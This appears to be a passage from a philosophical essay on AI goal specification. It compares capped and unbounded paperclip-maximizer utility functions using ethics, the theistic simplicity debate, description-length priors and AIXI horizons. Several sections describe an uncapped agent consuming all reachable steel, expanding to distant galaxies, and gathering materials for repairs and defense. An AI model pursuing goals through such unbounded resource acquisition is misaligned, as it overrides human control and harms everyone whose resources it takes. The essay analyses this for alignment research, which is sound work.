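The kinds of things people value are a better place to look for a default. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Hurka distinguishes "good enough" in the sense of reaching a fixed level from "good enough" in the sense of coming reasonably close to the best available outcome. If the fixed level is 10,000 paperclips and "reasonably close" means 80 percent, an agent that can make only 6,000 has to make all of them under the first standard and 4,800 under the second. An agent that can make a million has to make 10,000 under the first and 800,000 under the second. The capped goal resembles a fixed level. A percentage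 standard wouldn't limit how many paperclips an agent made if it kept finding more steel.

Hurka finds a fixed target attractive for happiness but unattractive for achievement. If someone is content, nobody has a duty to fetch her a chocolate bar. But Bach and Einstein could have reached any ordinary standard of achievement with very little effort, and Hurka doesn't think this would have ended their duty to develop their talents. He notices the same difference in everyday language, where people hope to be happy but hope to develop their talents to the full.

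Hurka's thresholds limit what people have a duty to do, so they don't show that the value of anything stops at a cap. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that a happy person can't become happier, just as a perfectly round circle can't become rounder. Hurka thinks she can, but that there is no duty to make her happier. His view does count against assuming that one pattern suits everything people value. Paperclips don't clearly belong with either happiness or achievement. Hurka's reasoning would favor having no limit if the agent cared about excelling at making paperclips, but it cares about the paperclips themselves.

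### A corner or a curve

Someone might accept that each paperclip needn't add the same value and still dislike how abruptly the capped agent stops valuing more of them. The function min(n, 10,000) rises by 1 with each paperclip up to ten thousand and then stays flat, so the value of the next paperclip, its marginal value, falls from 1 to 0 in a single step.

Under the levelling-off goal, the value of each additional paperclip declines gradually. The 10,001st is worth only about 0.01 percent less than the 10,000th, and no paperclip is worth more than about 0.02 percent less than the one before. Parfit objected less to this kind of gradual decline than to a sudden drop. But the like-units argument applies to the whole decline, because each paperclip is worth less than the identical one before it. An agent worried only about sudden drops could therefore adopt the levelling-off goal, while an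 agent that accepted the like-units argument would have to adopt one that values every paperclip equally.

The general form of the curve, n/(n + k), still contains a number, k, that nothing about paperclips determines. When the agent knows exactly what each action will produce, k makes no difference, because more paperclips are better for every positive k. But k matters when the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the agent must choose between 10,000 paperclips for certain and a coin toss between 40,000 and none. With k at 10,000, the certain option is worth 0.5 and the toss 0.4, so the agent declines the toss. With k at 100,000, the certain option is worth about 0.09 and the toss about 0.14, so it accepts.

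This way of smoothing the goal also removes the stopping point. A developer who wanted to keep it could lower the value of each additional paperclip gradually instead. For example, each paperclip could be worth 1 up to the 9,000th, and then each could be worth one two-thousandth less than the last, reaching zero at the 11,000th. The total value would level out at about 10,000. A capped goal therefore doesn't need a sudden drop, although this version has two unexplained numbers instead of the original's one.

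### Whether wanting without limit is natural

The objector sees the straight line as natural and the cap as an addition to it. Two ancient philosophers thought that wanting without limit was unnatural. They were writing about human needs, so by "natural" they meant suited to human life, which is different from being easy to state in some language.

In the first book of the *Politics*, Aristotle contrasts two ways of acquiring things. A household gathers the food and tools it needs to live well, and it can use only a limited amount of these, just as any craft can use only a limited amount of tools. Trade for the sake of money has no such limit, and Aristotle calls it unnatural. He thinks people who pile up money without end are intent on living but not on living well. By this standard, someone who needed paperclips to hold papers together would want a limited number.

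But Aristotle says this only about means. In the same discussion he says that every craft pursues its own end without limit, as medicine pursues health. Hurka cites a later passage of the *Politics* in which Aristotle says that useful things have a limit, but that more of what is good in itself is always better. The agent wants paperclips as an end, so an objector could quote Aristotle in favor of removing the cap.

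The example of medicine supports the objection less than it first seems to. A doctor who pursues health without limit tries to make the patient completely healthy, and then has nothing more to do. On this reading, the doctor pursues health as fully as possible, even though there is a limit to how much health the patient can have. An agent that keeps recounting its ten thousand paperclips to make sure they are all there also pursues its end without limit in this sense. Aristotle would probably think both paperclip agents are confused, since each treats a tool as an end, much as his traders treat money.

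Epicurus is more useful to someone defending a cap, because he limits the final end itself. He holds that pleasure is the goal of life, and in the third of his *Principal Doctrines* he says that pleasure reaches its greatest extent when all pain is gone. This cap isn't arbitrary, because there can't be less than no pain. In the fifteenth doctrine, he also says that the wealth nature requires is limited and easy to get, while the wealth people want because of empty opinions has no limit.

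The number of paperclips has a natural zero but no natural maximum, so Epicurus wouldn't support a cap of ten thousand. He wouldn't support "as many as possible" either, because an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has no bodily need that they could satisfy. By his standard, both goals would be empty.

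## Whether a goal without a number is simpler

The uncapped goal seems to have one clear advantage, which is that "as many paperclips as possible" contains no number to question. An objector could conclude that it is the simpler goal. Philosophers of religion have argued about a very similar claim for decades. Some of them think a God of unlimited power is a simpler explanation of the universe than one whose power is enormous but limited.

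### Unlimited power and very great power

The best-known defender of this view is Richard Swinburne, a philosopher at Oxford. He holds that, other things being equal, simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and that a hypothesis giving something an infinite value is simpler than one giving it a large finite value. His critics call the second claim principle P. Internet Infidels' *Revisiting Infinity* quotes a passage in which he compares an unlimited God to a particle with zero mass or infinite velocity, and a limited God to a particle with a mass of 0.34127 units or a velocity of 301,000 kilometers per second.

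As part of his case, Swinburne (2010), in *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe*, calls one mathematical idea simpler than another if you can understand the first without the second but not the second without the first. He says you can't understand 5 except as 4 + 1, so 5 is more complicated than 4, and large whole numbers are more complicated than small ones. But you can understand an infinite velocity without knowing what a googolplex is (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). Gwiazda (2009), in *Richard Swinburne, the existence of God, and principle P*, argues that this fails. As the blog Philosophical Disquisitions summarizes the reply, you can also understand a googolplex without understanding infinity, so neither is simpler by Swinburne's test. The same is true of ten thousand, which most children can count to in principle before they have any idea of infinity. You also don't have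 to reach ten thousand by adding ones, since it is 10 × 10 × 10 × 10.

Swinburne also appeals to the history of science. Medieval thinkers supposed that light travels infinitely fast, Newton's followers treated gravity as acting instantly, and physicists give the photon, the particle of light, a rest mass of exactly zero. He thinks they chose these values because they were simpler than finite ones that fitted the evidence equally well. M. C. Bradley (2002), in *The fine-tuning argument* (a different Bradley from the critic of satisficing), finds another explanation for each case. People see the flash of a distant cannon at once, so experience alone suggests that light is instantaneous. Instant gravity makes the motions of the planets easier to calculate. And special relativity would be inconsistent if the photon had any rest mass. The history is also mixed. Gwiazda points out that Empedocles,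 Francis Bacon and Galileo all preferred a finite speed of light, and they were right. Physicists also usually take a prediction of infinite density inside a black hole as a sign that the theory has broken down.

Swinburne's remaining argument is closest to the complaint about ten thousand paperclips. He says that a finite limit "cries out for an explanation" of why it is there and not somewhere else, while the absence of a limit doesn't. Bradley answers that a theory can make people curious without being less likely to be true, and that raising questions isn't a kind of complexity. He adds that unlimited power "surely raises an exactly parallel question" about why it should exist. This is the tu quoque reply again, applied to power instead of paperclips. According to *A Response to Philip Goff's 'Limited God Hypothesis'* (Woolfe, 2024), Goff, a philosopher who believes in a limited God,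 defends the limits in the same way.

Poston (2020), in *The intrinsic probability of grand explanatory theories*, sides with Swinburne about limits. He counts an unexplained finite limit against a theory because he thinks a good explanation traces limits back to something deeper that has none. But he presents this as an assumption, and someone who accepts Bradley's reply has no reason to grant it.

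Swinburne adds that zero and infinity have a neatness that other numbers lack. Gwiazda replies that Swinburne also treats one as no more complicated than zero, so a God with a single unit of power should be as simple as a God with infinite power. For the paperclip agent, the corresponding goal is min(n, 1), which one paperclip fully satisfies. If neatness were a reason to replace a cap of ten thousand, the agent could replace it with one just as well as with infinity.

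### Unbroken curves and laws without exceptions

Miller (2015), in *Is theism a simple hypothesis?*, concedes many of these objections and defends principle P on different grounds. He first replaces the word "infinite" with "limitless", the property he says matters, partly because the philosopher Quentin Smith had accused Swinburne of using "infinite" in several senses, including instantaneous, maximal and larger than any finite number. "Limitless" also describes the uncapped goal better, since that goal assigns a finite utility to every particular number of paperclips but sets no upper limit.

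The graph of y = 1/x rises without limit as x approaches zero. Miller argues that making it bend at some great height, drop to the axis and stop would take a much longer formula. The capped goal seems to have the same fault, because it follows the line y = n for a while and then breaks off. He makes a similar point about the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., whose first twenty terms add up to about 1.999998, while the infinite series adds up to exactly 2 and has a shorter formula.

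His second example supports unbounded maximization less than the first. An agent could value its first paperclip at 1, the next at a half, the next at a quarter and so on. This rule would continue forever without a break, and it contains no number like ten thousand, but the agent's total utility would never reach 2. Like the levelling-off goal, it avoids a sudden cap without making utility unlimited.

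Miller's main argument compares the hypothesis that all protons have the same charge with the hypothesis that all but one do. There are so many protons that nobody would expect to have found the exception yet, so the evidence fits both hypotheses almost equally well. Yet scientists are confident of the first. Miller infers that they must have thought it far more probable before seeing any evidence, and that it is simpler because it has no exceptions. He says the same of a God who can do everything, compared with one who can do everything except scratch his left ear.

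In an exchange with Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Matthew Adelstein similarly gives two signs that a limit makes a theory worse. One is that the shortest way to state the theory is to describe something unlimited and then add the limit. The other is that the limit could just as well have been somewhere else. A cap of ten thousand paperclips shows both signs. The capped agent's rule, "each paperclip adds 1, up to the ten-thousandth", is the unlimited rule "each paperclip adds 1" with a limit added, and the limit could just as well have been a different number.

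But the rule "no paperclip adds anything" has no exceptions either. Miller also allows that a restriction counts little against a hypothesis when there is a good reason for it, as when God never does evil because he has no wish to. Scientists have good evidence that nature works the same way everywhere, but experience suggests that many of the wants of people and animals are limited. It would therefore be unwise to assume that an unfamiliar creature wants everything without limit.

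### Simple hypotheses and simple goals

This debate is about which hypotheses are true. Swinburne thinks simplicity is a sign of truth, and his critics either doubt this or deny that an infinite God is simple. A goal can't be true or false, so the debate can't settle whether an agent should prefer a goal because it is simple to state. The debate does apply to someone watching an agent and trying to work out its goal, because "This machine wants paperclips without limit" is a hypothesis that is either true or false.

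When Swinburne discusses how to infer what people want and can do, his examples of simple wants mostly have limits. He says that if someone writes the first chapter of a book and then the second, it is simpler to credit them with one purpose, writing the book, than with two. Since a book has a last chapter, nobody would infer that the person wanted to write as many chapters as possible. He also gives the example of a desire to eat that grows when a person has gone without food and shrinks after a meal. If someone walks one mile on one day and two on another, he infers the power to walk at least two miles a day, not to walk forever. In each case he looks for a single general explanation of several actions, which doesn't have to be unlimited.

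### What a cap costs in bits

Judging simplicity by counting ideas quickly becomes a matter of taste. Langtry (2011), in *Swinburne on the Simplicity of Theism*, points out that being a bachelor could count as two properties (being unmarried and being a man) or four (being unmarried, adult, male and human). Description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that states a goal or hypothesis in a chosen language, gives a more definite answer. Miller (2018), in *The intrinsic probability of theism*, doubts that anyone could translate "God exists" into such a language objectively, and Langtry notes that, as far as he knew, such measures had been worked out only for fitting curves to data. That is less of a problem here, because a utility function over numbers of paperclips is a curve.

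Under a simplicity prior based on description length, a goal that takes L bits to state gets a starting weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. That weight is the chance of writing a particular L-bit program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular three-bit program comes up one time in eight, and a particular ten-bit program one time in 1,024. The language must be designed so that no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, which lets a reader know where each program ends and guarantees that the weights add up to no more than 1.

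Numbers must be written in a code with the same property. The information theorist Peter Elias published several such codes in 1975, and the gamma code is among the simplest. It puts zeros in front of a binary number, one fewer than the number has digits, so the reader knows how many digits to expect.

| Number | Gamma code | Bits | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 010 | 3 | 1/8 |
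| 3 | 011 | 3 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 00100 | 5 | 1/32 |
| 10,000 | thirteen zeros, then 10011100010000 | 27 | about 1 in 134 million |

The capped goal, min(n, 10,000), also needs an instruction to take the smaller of two numbers. Suppose the language has 32 instructions with equal-length codes, so "min" takes 5 bits. Together with the 27 bits for the number 10,000, this makes the capped goal 32 bits longer than the uncapped goal, which is just n. Before any evidence, the uncapped goal is therefore 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, times as probable.

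The 32 bits saved by leaving out the cap are few compared with the number needed to define a paperclip. The definition "a piece of bent wire used for holding sheets of paper together" has 62 characters, which is 496 bits at the usual eight bits per character. Deleting the word "bent" and the space after it would save 40 bits, more than deleting the cap. A better code would shorten the text, but the agent would also need to know what wire and paper are. In the exchange with Adelstein, Alexander makes the same complaint about describing God as a "mind without limits". He says the phrase takes up only 19 bytes, but you can't run it on a computer and get a mind, so the right measure is the length of a program that works. A program that could recognize paperclips through a camera might take up a megabyte, or 8 million bits, and a cap would make it 0.0004 percent longer.

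The length of the paperclip definition doesn't reduce the uncapped goal's advantage over the capped one. Both goals contain the same definition, so those bits cancel out and the ratio is still 4.3 billion. The length does matter if the agent is free to change any part of its goal. Someone looking for the shortest possible goal would replace the paperclip with something easier to define, such as an iron atom, because removing the cap saves only 32 bits and leaves the other 8 million. A capped goal of ten thousand iron atoms would probably be far shorter than a goal of unlimited paperclips.

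The gamma code also has no shorter way to write round numbers such as ten thousand. It uses 27 bits for every number from 8,192 to 16,383, so 10,000 takes as many bits as 9,973. Now suppose the language also has a short way to write powers. Each number starts with one bit showing whether it is an ordinary number in the gamma code or a power. If it is a power, its base and exponent follow, each in the same format. Ten thousand can then be written as 10 to the power of 4, which takes 1 + 8 + 6 = 15 bits, while 9,973 takes 28. With "min" included, a cap at ten thousand takes 20 bits, and the uncapped goal's advantage drops from 4.3 billion to about a million.

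In this language a googolplex takes only 32 bits, four more than 9,973, because it can be written as 10^(10^100). So a very large number can have a short description, and a prior that favors short descriptions isn't the same as one that favors small numbers or infinite ones. A cap of a googolplex paperclips would make no practical difference, since the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

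### Adding up all the caps

The 32 bits specify a cap at exactly ten thousand. To find the probability that an agent has any cap at all, we add up the weights of every possible cap. In the gamma code, the number 1 has a weight of 1/2, the numbers 2 and 3 together have 1/4, the numbers from 4 to 7 together have 1/8, and so on. These weights add up to exactly 1, so only the 5 bits for "min" reduce the combined probability of the capped goals. This makes the uncapped goal 32 times as probable as all of them together. If those are the only possibilities, the chance that the agent has a cap is 1 in 33, or about 3 percent.

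Mark Wynn had raised the same issue about God in *Some Reflections on Richard Swinburne's Argument from Design* (1993). He grants that an infinite designer may be more probable than any one finite designer. But there are countless possible finite designers and only one infinite one, so he concludes that, other things being equal, the designer is more likely to be finite. Leadership University's lecture notes *Objections to Design* likewise say that the simplest hypothesis may not be more likely than all its rivals combined.

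Adding up the caps raises their probability from one in 4.3 billion to about 3 percent. But a group with infinitely many members isn't necessarily the more probable option. Infinitely many possibilities can't all have the same positive probability, because the total would exceed 1, so most must have very little. The code determines which ones get more. In the gamma code, a cap at a single paperclip has half of the group's weight, and all the caps at 8,192 or above share 1/8,192 of it.

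Miller replies to Wynn with the protons again. Any proton could be the exception, so there are vastly more versions of the law with an exception than without one. Scientists still think the law without exceptions is more probable than all the others together. This shows that one simple possibility can outweigh a huge number of complicated ones, as the uncapped goal does here by 32 to 1. It doesn't show how large the advantage should be for goals, since nobody has surveyed enough AI agents to know how often their goals are capped.

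Miller's later survey explains why a more specific theory is sometimes less probable: A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. This doesn't make the capped goal less probable than the uncapped one, because the uncapped goal isn't the capped goal with a claim left out. Each makes its own claim about paperclips after the ten-thousandth. The hypothesis that claims less is that the first ten thousand count equally and the later ones may or may not, and it is more probable than either goal.

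### How soon evidence outweighs the cost

An agent's behavior is evidence about its goal, so an observer can usually do better than guess from simplicity. Suppose an agent can make any number of paperclips on each run, and an observer sees it stop at exactly ten thousand. Assume that it would always stop there if its goal were capped at ten thousand, and would stop there by mistake in 1 percent of runs if its goal were uncapped. Each such stop then multiplies the odds in favor of the cap by a hundred, which is about 6.6 bits of evidence (the base-2 logarithm of 100).

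| Stops at 10,000 | Bits of evidence for the cap | Probability of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 1 in 4.3 billion |
| 1 | 6.6 | about 1 in 43 million |
| 2 | 13.3 | about 1 in 430,000 |
| 3 | 19.9 | about 1 in 4,300 |
| 4 | 26.6 | about 2 percent |
| 5 | 33.2 | about 70 percent |
| 6 | 39.9 | more than 99 percent |

These figures cover only two goals, a cap at exactly ten thousand and no cap, and they count the full 32 bits for the cap. Five stops are enough to overcome a prior that made the uncapped goal billions of times as probable as the capped one. In the language with powers, where the cap takes only 20 bits, four stops are enough.

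The calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. If an uncapped agent stops at ten thousand because its collecting bin is full, it will stop there every time, and an observer will learn nothing from the fifth stop that they didn't learn from the first. The observer would learn more by supplying a larger bin. A run that ends at six thousand for lack of steel is also no evidence for or against a cap at ten thousand, because an agent with either goal would have used all the steel.

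In another way, the calculation favors the uncapped goal too much. A machine that stops by mistake could stop at any number, so it would rarely stop at exactly ten thousand. Suppose the uncapped agent stops by mistake in 1 percent of runs, at numbers distributed in proportion to their gamma-code weights. The chance that it stops at ten thousand is then 1 percent of 2^−27. An observer who began by considering every possible cap also gave ten thousand a share of 2^−27 among the caps. The two factors of 2^−27 cancel, so only the 5 bits for "min" remain to be overcome. A single stop at ten thousand changes the odds from 32 to 1 against a cap to about 3 to 1 in favor of a cap at that number.

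The prior therefore matters most when there is little evidence, or when the evidence fits both goals. A code for whole numbers can't show whether training an AI system involves a similar preference for simple goals, because that depends on how neural networks learn.

### Simple in which language?

All these figures depend on the language. The 5 bits for "min" came from a language in which a goal has no cap unless someone adds one. Suppose instead that every goal has a box for a cap, like the quantity box on an order form. One bit shows whether the box is empty, and if it isn't, a number follows in the gamma code. Both answers take one bit, so all the capped goals together have exactly the same weight as the uncapped goal, although a cap of ten thousand still takes 27 more bits than an empty box.

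In some languages, a capped goal even takes less code than an uncapped one. Certain chips use saturating arithmetic, in which a number that reaches the largest value the chip can store stays there. If a 16-bit counter on such a chip counts paperclips, it stops at 65,535. A program that uses the counter's value as its utility has the utility function min(n, 65,535), where n is the number of paperclips, and its author would have to write extra code to let the count go higher.

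A theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. If two programming languages can both run any program, then a program in one can include a translator for the other, so description lengths in the two languages differ by at most the length of a translator. The theorem helps when two descriptions differ by millions of bits, but not when they differ by 32, because a translator can easily take thousands.

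The comparison also depends on how the cap is measured. Swinburne says that to have infinite power is to have zero limits, and that zero is simple. The paperclip goal can be treated the same way by writing it as min(n, 1/t), so that an uncapped goal has t = 0 and a cap of ten thousand has t = 0.0001. Both goals then contain a number, though one is zero. In his 2015 paper, Miller warns that changing the measure in this way leads to Bertrand's paradox. Consider cubes with sides between 1 and 2 centimeters. If every side length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides under 1.5 centimeters. If every face area is equally likely, half have sides under about 1.58 centimeters. The gap can be far larger for caps. If every cap from one to a million is equally likely, about 99 percent of them are ten thousand or more. If every value of t between 0 and 1 is equally likely, only 0.01 percent are.

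The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a famous example of how simplicity depends on language, using a made-up color word, "grue". In Poston's version, something is grue if someone examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but those first examined after 2050 will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue. "Grue" looks more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on which words you start with. Let "bleen" mean the reverse, blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise.

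We can invent similar words for paperclips, with "firsts" meaning an agent's first 10,000 paperclips and "extras" meaning any beyond those. An agent with 12,000 paperclips has 10,000 firsts and 2,000 extras. In a language where these words are basic, the capped goal is "maximize firsts", which contains no number, and the uncapped goal is the longer "maximize firsts plus extras".

Swinburne would object that these words are artificial. He thinks "green" is simpler than "grue" because people can tell whether something is green by looking, but to tell whether it is grue they also need to know the date. Similarly, an agent normally has to count its other paperclips to know whether a new one is a first or an extra. But this depends on how the agent perceives things. If it keeps its paperclips on a rack with ten thousand slots, it can see at a glance whether there is room for another first, while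 finding the total would take more work. Poston also doubts that being easy to observe makes a theory more likely to be true. He says it only makes the theory easier for creatures like us to check.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1983 that some properties are more natural than others, regardless of the words people use. Mass and electric charge are among the most natural, green is less so, and grue much less. He wanted scientific theories to be compared for simplicity in a language whose basic words stand for the most natural properties. Without a rule like this, anyone could invent a word F for whatever exists in a world where their theory is true, and then state the whole theory, however complicated, as "everything is F".

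Lewis's proposal would probably support the objector, but only on the cap. The plain number of paperclips seems more natural than the number of firsts, because its definition doesn't single out the ten-thousandth. But defining "paperclip" in terms of mass and charge would take an immensely long description, so the cap would again be a very small part of the goal's full description.

Lewis applied the same idea to working out what people want. He thought that, other things being equal, we should sooner credit someone with a basic desire to live a long time than with a desire to live a long time unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. An observer following this advice would begin by doubting that an agent wants exactly ten thousand paperclips. But if the agent keeps stopping at ten thousand with plenty of steel left, the observer has good reason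 to drop that doubt.

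## The choices hidden inside "maximize X"

The comparison in bits used the same definition of a paperclip for both goals and measured only what a cap would add. But even with that definition, "as many paperclips as possible" doesn't specify how small a paperclip may be, when to count them, or which gambles are worth taking.

Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, shows how quickly such choices accumulate. It asks for a program that would create about as much diamond as is physically possible, a goal chosen because diamond seems easy to define. The measure counts carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms and adds up the time each atom spends in that state. One diamond that lasts a thousand years therefore scores the same as a thousand diamonds of the same size that last a year each. Surface atoms have fewer than four carbon neighbors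 and aren't counted, so the agent would prefer large stones to dust. Either choice could reasonably have been different. An early version specified three neighbors, which would have described graphite, the soft carbon in pencils, until a reader asked whether the number should be four.

"Maximize paperclips" leaves at least six choices open, several of them numbers. A capped goal requires the same choices and one more number, the cap.

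| Choice | Must the capped goal make it too? | How far each goal's outcome depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one paperclip, and how small it may be | Yes | Capped: little, since any version needs little steel. Uncapped: it decides what fills the world |
| Number, mass or share of the universe | Yes | Capped: a lot, since ten thousand clips are cheap and ten thousand tons of them are not. Uncapped: it decides whether tiny clips are best |
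| Region | Yes | Capped: a lot if existing clips count. Uncapped: from one room to billions of galaxies |
| Deadline, and how long clips must last | Yes | Capped: little for a count at midnight, a lot if clips must last forever. Uncapped: a lot |
| Discount on later clips | Yes | Capped: little, if it can finish in a day. Uncapped: it decides whether distant galaxies are worth the trip |
| Attitude to risk | Yes, below the cap | Capped: it matters only while ten thousand is in doubt. Uncapped: it matters at every scale |
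| The cap | Only the capped goal needs a number | Capped: it sets the total. Uncapped: none |

### One gram or one microgram

Suppose the minimum weight for a paperclip could be set at either 1 gram or 1 microgram. A 1-microgram clip of the usual shape would be about a third of a millimeter long. An agent capped at 10,000 clips that tries to save steel would need 10 kilograms under the first definition and 10 milligrams under the second. These amounts differ by a factor of a million, but both are negligible. An uncapped agent uses all the steel it can reach under either definition. The minimum weight only determines whether that steel becomes usable paperclips or specks too small to hold two sheets of paper together.

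Now suppose the agent isn't sure which minimum is right. The capped agent doesn't have to settle the question, because ten thousand 1-gram clips satisfy both versions of its goal. But with a metric ton of steel, the uncapped agent must choose between making a million 1-gram clips, which count under either minimum, and a trillion 1-microgram clips, which count only under the smaller one. If it compares only expected counts, it will make the tiny clips whenever it gives the smaller minimum more than a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so it could use all the world's steel based on a very unlikely reading of "paperclip".

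New discoveries can raise the same kind of question. The tutorial *ontology identification* describes a diamond maximizer whose makers knew about atoms but not about nuclei. Once the agent learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than the most common form of carbon, counts toward its goal. The tutorial compares the agent to people who knew only humans and rocks, then discovered chimpanzees and wondered how much to care about them. A capped agent can usually meet its goal with undisputed cases, but an uncapped agent will use those up and have to decide whether the disputed ones count.

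If the agent cares about the total mass of its paperclips, their size doesn't matter, because a ton of steel is worth the same in clips of any size. If it cares about the share of the universe's matter that is paperclips, its utility can't exceed 100 percent, so its utility function is bounded even though the instruction to "maximize" mentions no limit.

### In this room or in our lightcone

Some limits look less arbitrary than ten thousand. For an agent planning ahead, "in our lightcone" means everywhere that light leaving here now could ever reach. Physics determines the size of that region, so nobody has to choose a figure. "In this room" depends more on human conventions, such as whether the doorway belongs to the room and whether it is still the same room after the agent knocks down a wall.

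Physics offers several boundaries. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that our actions could affect things up to 16.5 billion light-years away, whereas we can already observe things out to 46.4 billion. *The Expanding Universe* (2025) also describes the Hubble sphere, whose edge is the distance at which galaxies recede at the speed of light. Each of these spheres depends on where and when it is drawn. An agent in another galaxy would draw its sphere around itself, and light that leaves Earth next year will miss about three galaxies that light leaving today could reach. Ord also calls planets, solar systems and galaxies natural stopping points for a civilization, because making fuller use of one seems much easier than moving up to the next. So physics can supply the size of a limit once someone has picked the kind of limit, but "on this planet" is as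 defensible a choice as "in our lightcone".

A physical limit on what an agent can get is not a cap on its goal. The affectable region holds about 20 billion galaxies, so an agent starting from Earth could make only so many paperclips. The maximum depends partly on the agent's technology. By Ord's figures, spacecraft with a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as those traveling at nearly light speed. The maximum also depends on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. If that model were wrong and more galaxies came within reach, the uncapped agent would go after them without any change in its goal, while an agent that cared only about paperclips within 16.5 billion light-years would not. Until then the two would behave alike, because neither could reach anything beyond that distance.

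Counting only the clips in one room is much closer to a cap. A room of 50 cubic meters can hold at most about 390 metric tons of steel, or 390 million 1-gram clips. The goal is still uncapped by the definition used here, because another clip in the room is always an improvement, but the agent soon runs out of space unless it can enlarge the room.

The region can matter even more to the capped agent. The world already contains far more than ten thousand paperclips, so an agent that counts them all has already reached its cap. For an agent whose utility is n, the existing clips add the same amount to every option, so they don't affect its decisions.

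### Deadlines and discounts

The most careful attempt to define a pure maximizer, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, has run into a problem with time. AIXI considers every computable theory of its environment, gives simpler theories more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it exactly, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats it as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which sets out the model, says that its "only significant arbitrariness" is the horizon, meaning how far ahead the agent adds up its rewards. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) also lists the programming language used to measure simplicity and the sets of possible observations and actions as sources of arbitrariness.

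*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives an example of how much the horizon matters. An agent gets one unit of reward for each day of holiday and nothing for a day of work. Ten working days in a row earn it 100 days off, and 100 in a row earn it 10,000. It should work for ten days and then rest if it will run for 110 days, but work for 100 if it will run for 10,100. With no deadline, working longer always earns a longer holiday, so the agent never takes one and its total reward is zero.

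Discounting is the usual alternative to a deadline. Suppose each step into the future multiplies a reward's value by 0.95. The agent then looks about 20 steps ahead, and a reward of 0.7 that is 100 steps away is worth about 0.004. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) objects that this only turns the relative weight of near and far rewards into a free parameter. It prefers to divide a reward i steps away by i², which avoids choosing a time scale but still requires choosing the exponent 2. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* favors a discount that depends on the description length of the step's number. That removes the exponent but brings back the choice of language, and oddly, a reward at step 1,000,000 could count for more than the same reward at step 999,983.

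These choices change what agents do. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) adapted a simulator for AIXI-like agents to accept any discount function. One discount made the agent look further ahead as it aged, which affected when it collected distant rewards. A hyperbolic discount, which falls steeply at first and then levels off, could make the agent procrastinate.

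The discount rate largely determines when, and whether, an uncapped agent would expand to distant galaxies. With no discount, it would be in no hurry. Ord estimates that a year's delay shrinks the affectable universe by about one part in 5 billion, so the agent should wait a year for any larger proportional gain in the speed of its ships. It might spend millions of years preparing. If it instead discounts later paperclips by 1 percent a year, a paperclip made a million years from now is worth less than 10^−4,000 of one made today, and a single paperclip today outweighs everything it could make from a distant galaxy. It would still use up the steel nearby, probably faster than it would with no discount.

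Discounting the future hardly affects a capped agent that can finish its work this afternoon, but a cap can fail to limit an agent whose paperclips have to last. Suppose the agent wants ten thousand paperclips to exist at every moment from now on, and adds up its utility year by year. A century is then worth a million paperclip-years, and another century is worth a million more. Because this total has no cap, the agent always has a reason to secure more materials for repairs and defense. Capping the number of paperclips limits the agent only if the goal also specifies when to stop counting.

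### Whether one and zero are privileged

"As many as possible" ranks any two known amounts but doesn't determine which gambles to take. Suppose an agent's utility is n^a, with a positive exponent a. Like the k in the levelling-off goal, n/(n + k), the exponent matters only when outcomes are uncertain. An exponent of 1 gives the uncapped agent, which prefers a coin toss between 30,000 paperclips and none to a certain 10,000. With an exponent of 0.5, the toss has an expected utility of about 87 and the certain 10,000 has a utility of 100, so the agent declines the toss. The agent's preference switches at an exponent of about 0.63. With an exponent of 2, the agent would give up the certain 10,000 even for a toss between 15,000 and none, which yields 7,500 on average.

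Someone defending the uncapped goal can answer that an exponent of 1 and a discount of 0 are special values. Nobody needs to write them down, since n^1 is just n. Among these curves, only the straight line makes every paperclip add the same amount, and only a zero discount makes the date irrelevant. If having no cap is special in the same way, the uncapped goal would have every parameter at its special value, while min(n, 10,000), which also has an exponent of 1 and no discount, would differ only in its cap.

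This answer is good as far as it goes, and the case for zero is stronger than the case for one. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, surveyed experts on how governments should weigh the distant future. The most common answer in both fields was that well-being shouldn't count for less merely because it comes later, although only 25 percent of the economists gave it, against 64 percent of the philosophers. The economist Frank Ramsey had called discounting for time alone "ethically indefensible". But few of the experts would value extra consumption equally at every income. On a scale of how fast its value falls as people get richer, where 0 means it doesn't fall, the median answer was 1.0 among economists and 1.3 among philosophers. At 1.0, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income.

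The survey suggests that people who accept a zero discount rate for time as the default needn't also assume by default that value rises in proportion to quantity. It doesn't show that an agent should value each additional paperclip less than the last, because only 15 philosophers gave any figures and consumption is mostly a means to well-being.

The exponent also depends on what the agent counts. If an agent values pairs of paperclips, its utility from n paperclips is n(n − 1)/2. This utility is linear in pairs, but the agent gambles with paperclips almost exactly as if its exponent were 2. Linear utility can therefore be the default only if something else has already determined the unit.

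Several of the goal's other parameters have no obvious "off" setting. Even with the minimum weight set to zero, the agent has to work out how few atoms can make a bent wire. If the goal doesn't state how long a paperclip must last, an instant could be enough, or it could have to last forever. Under the first reading, the agent might melt down each paperclip as soon as it was finished and reuse the steel for the next.

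## What happens when there is no largest amount

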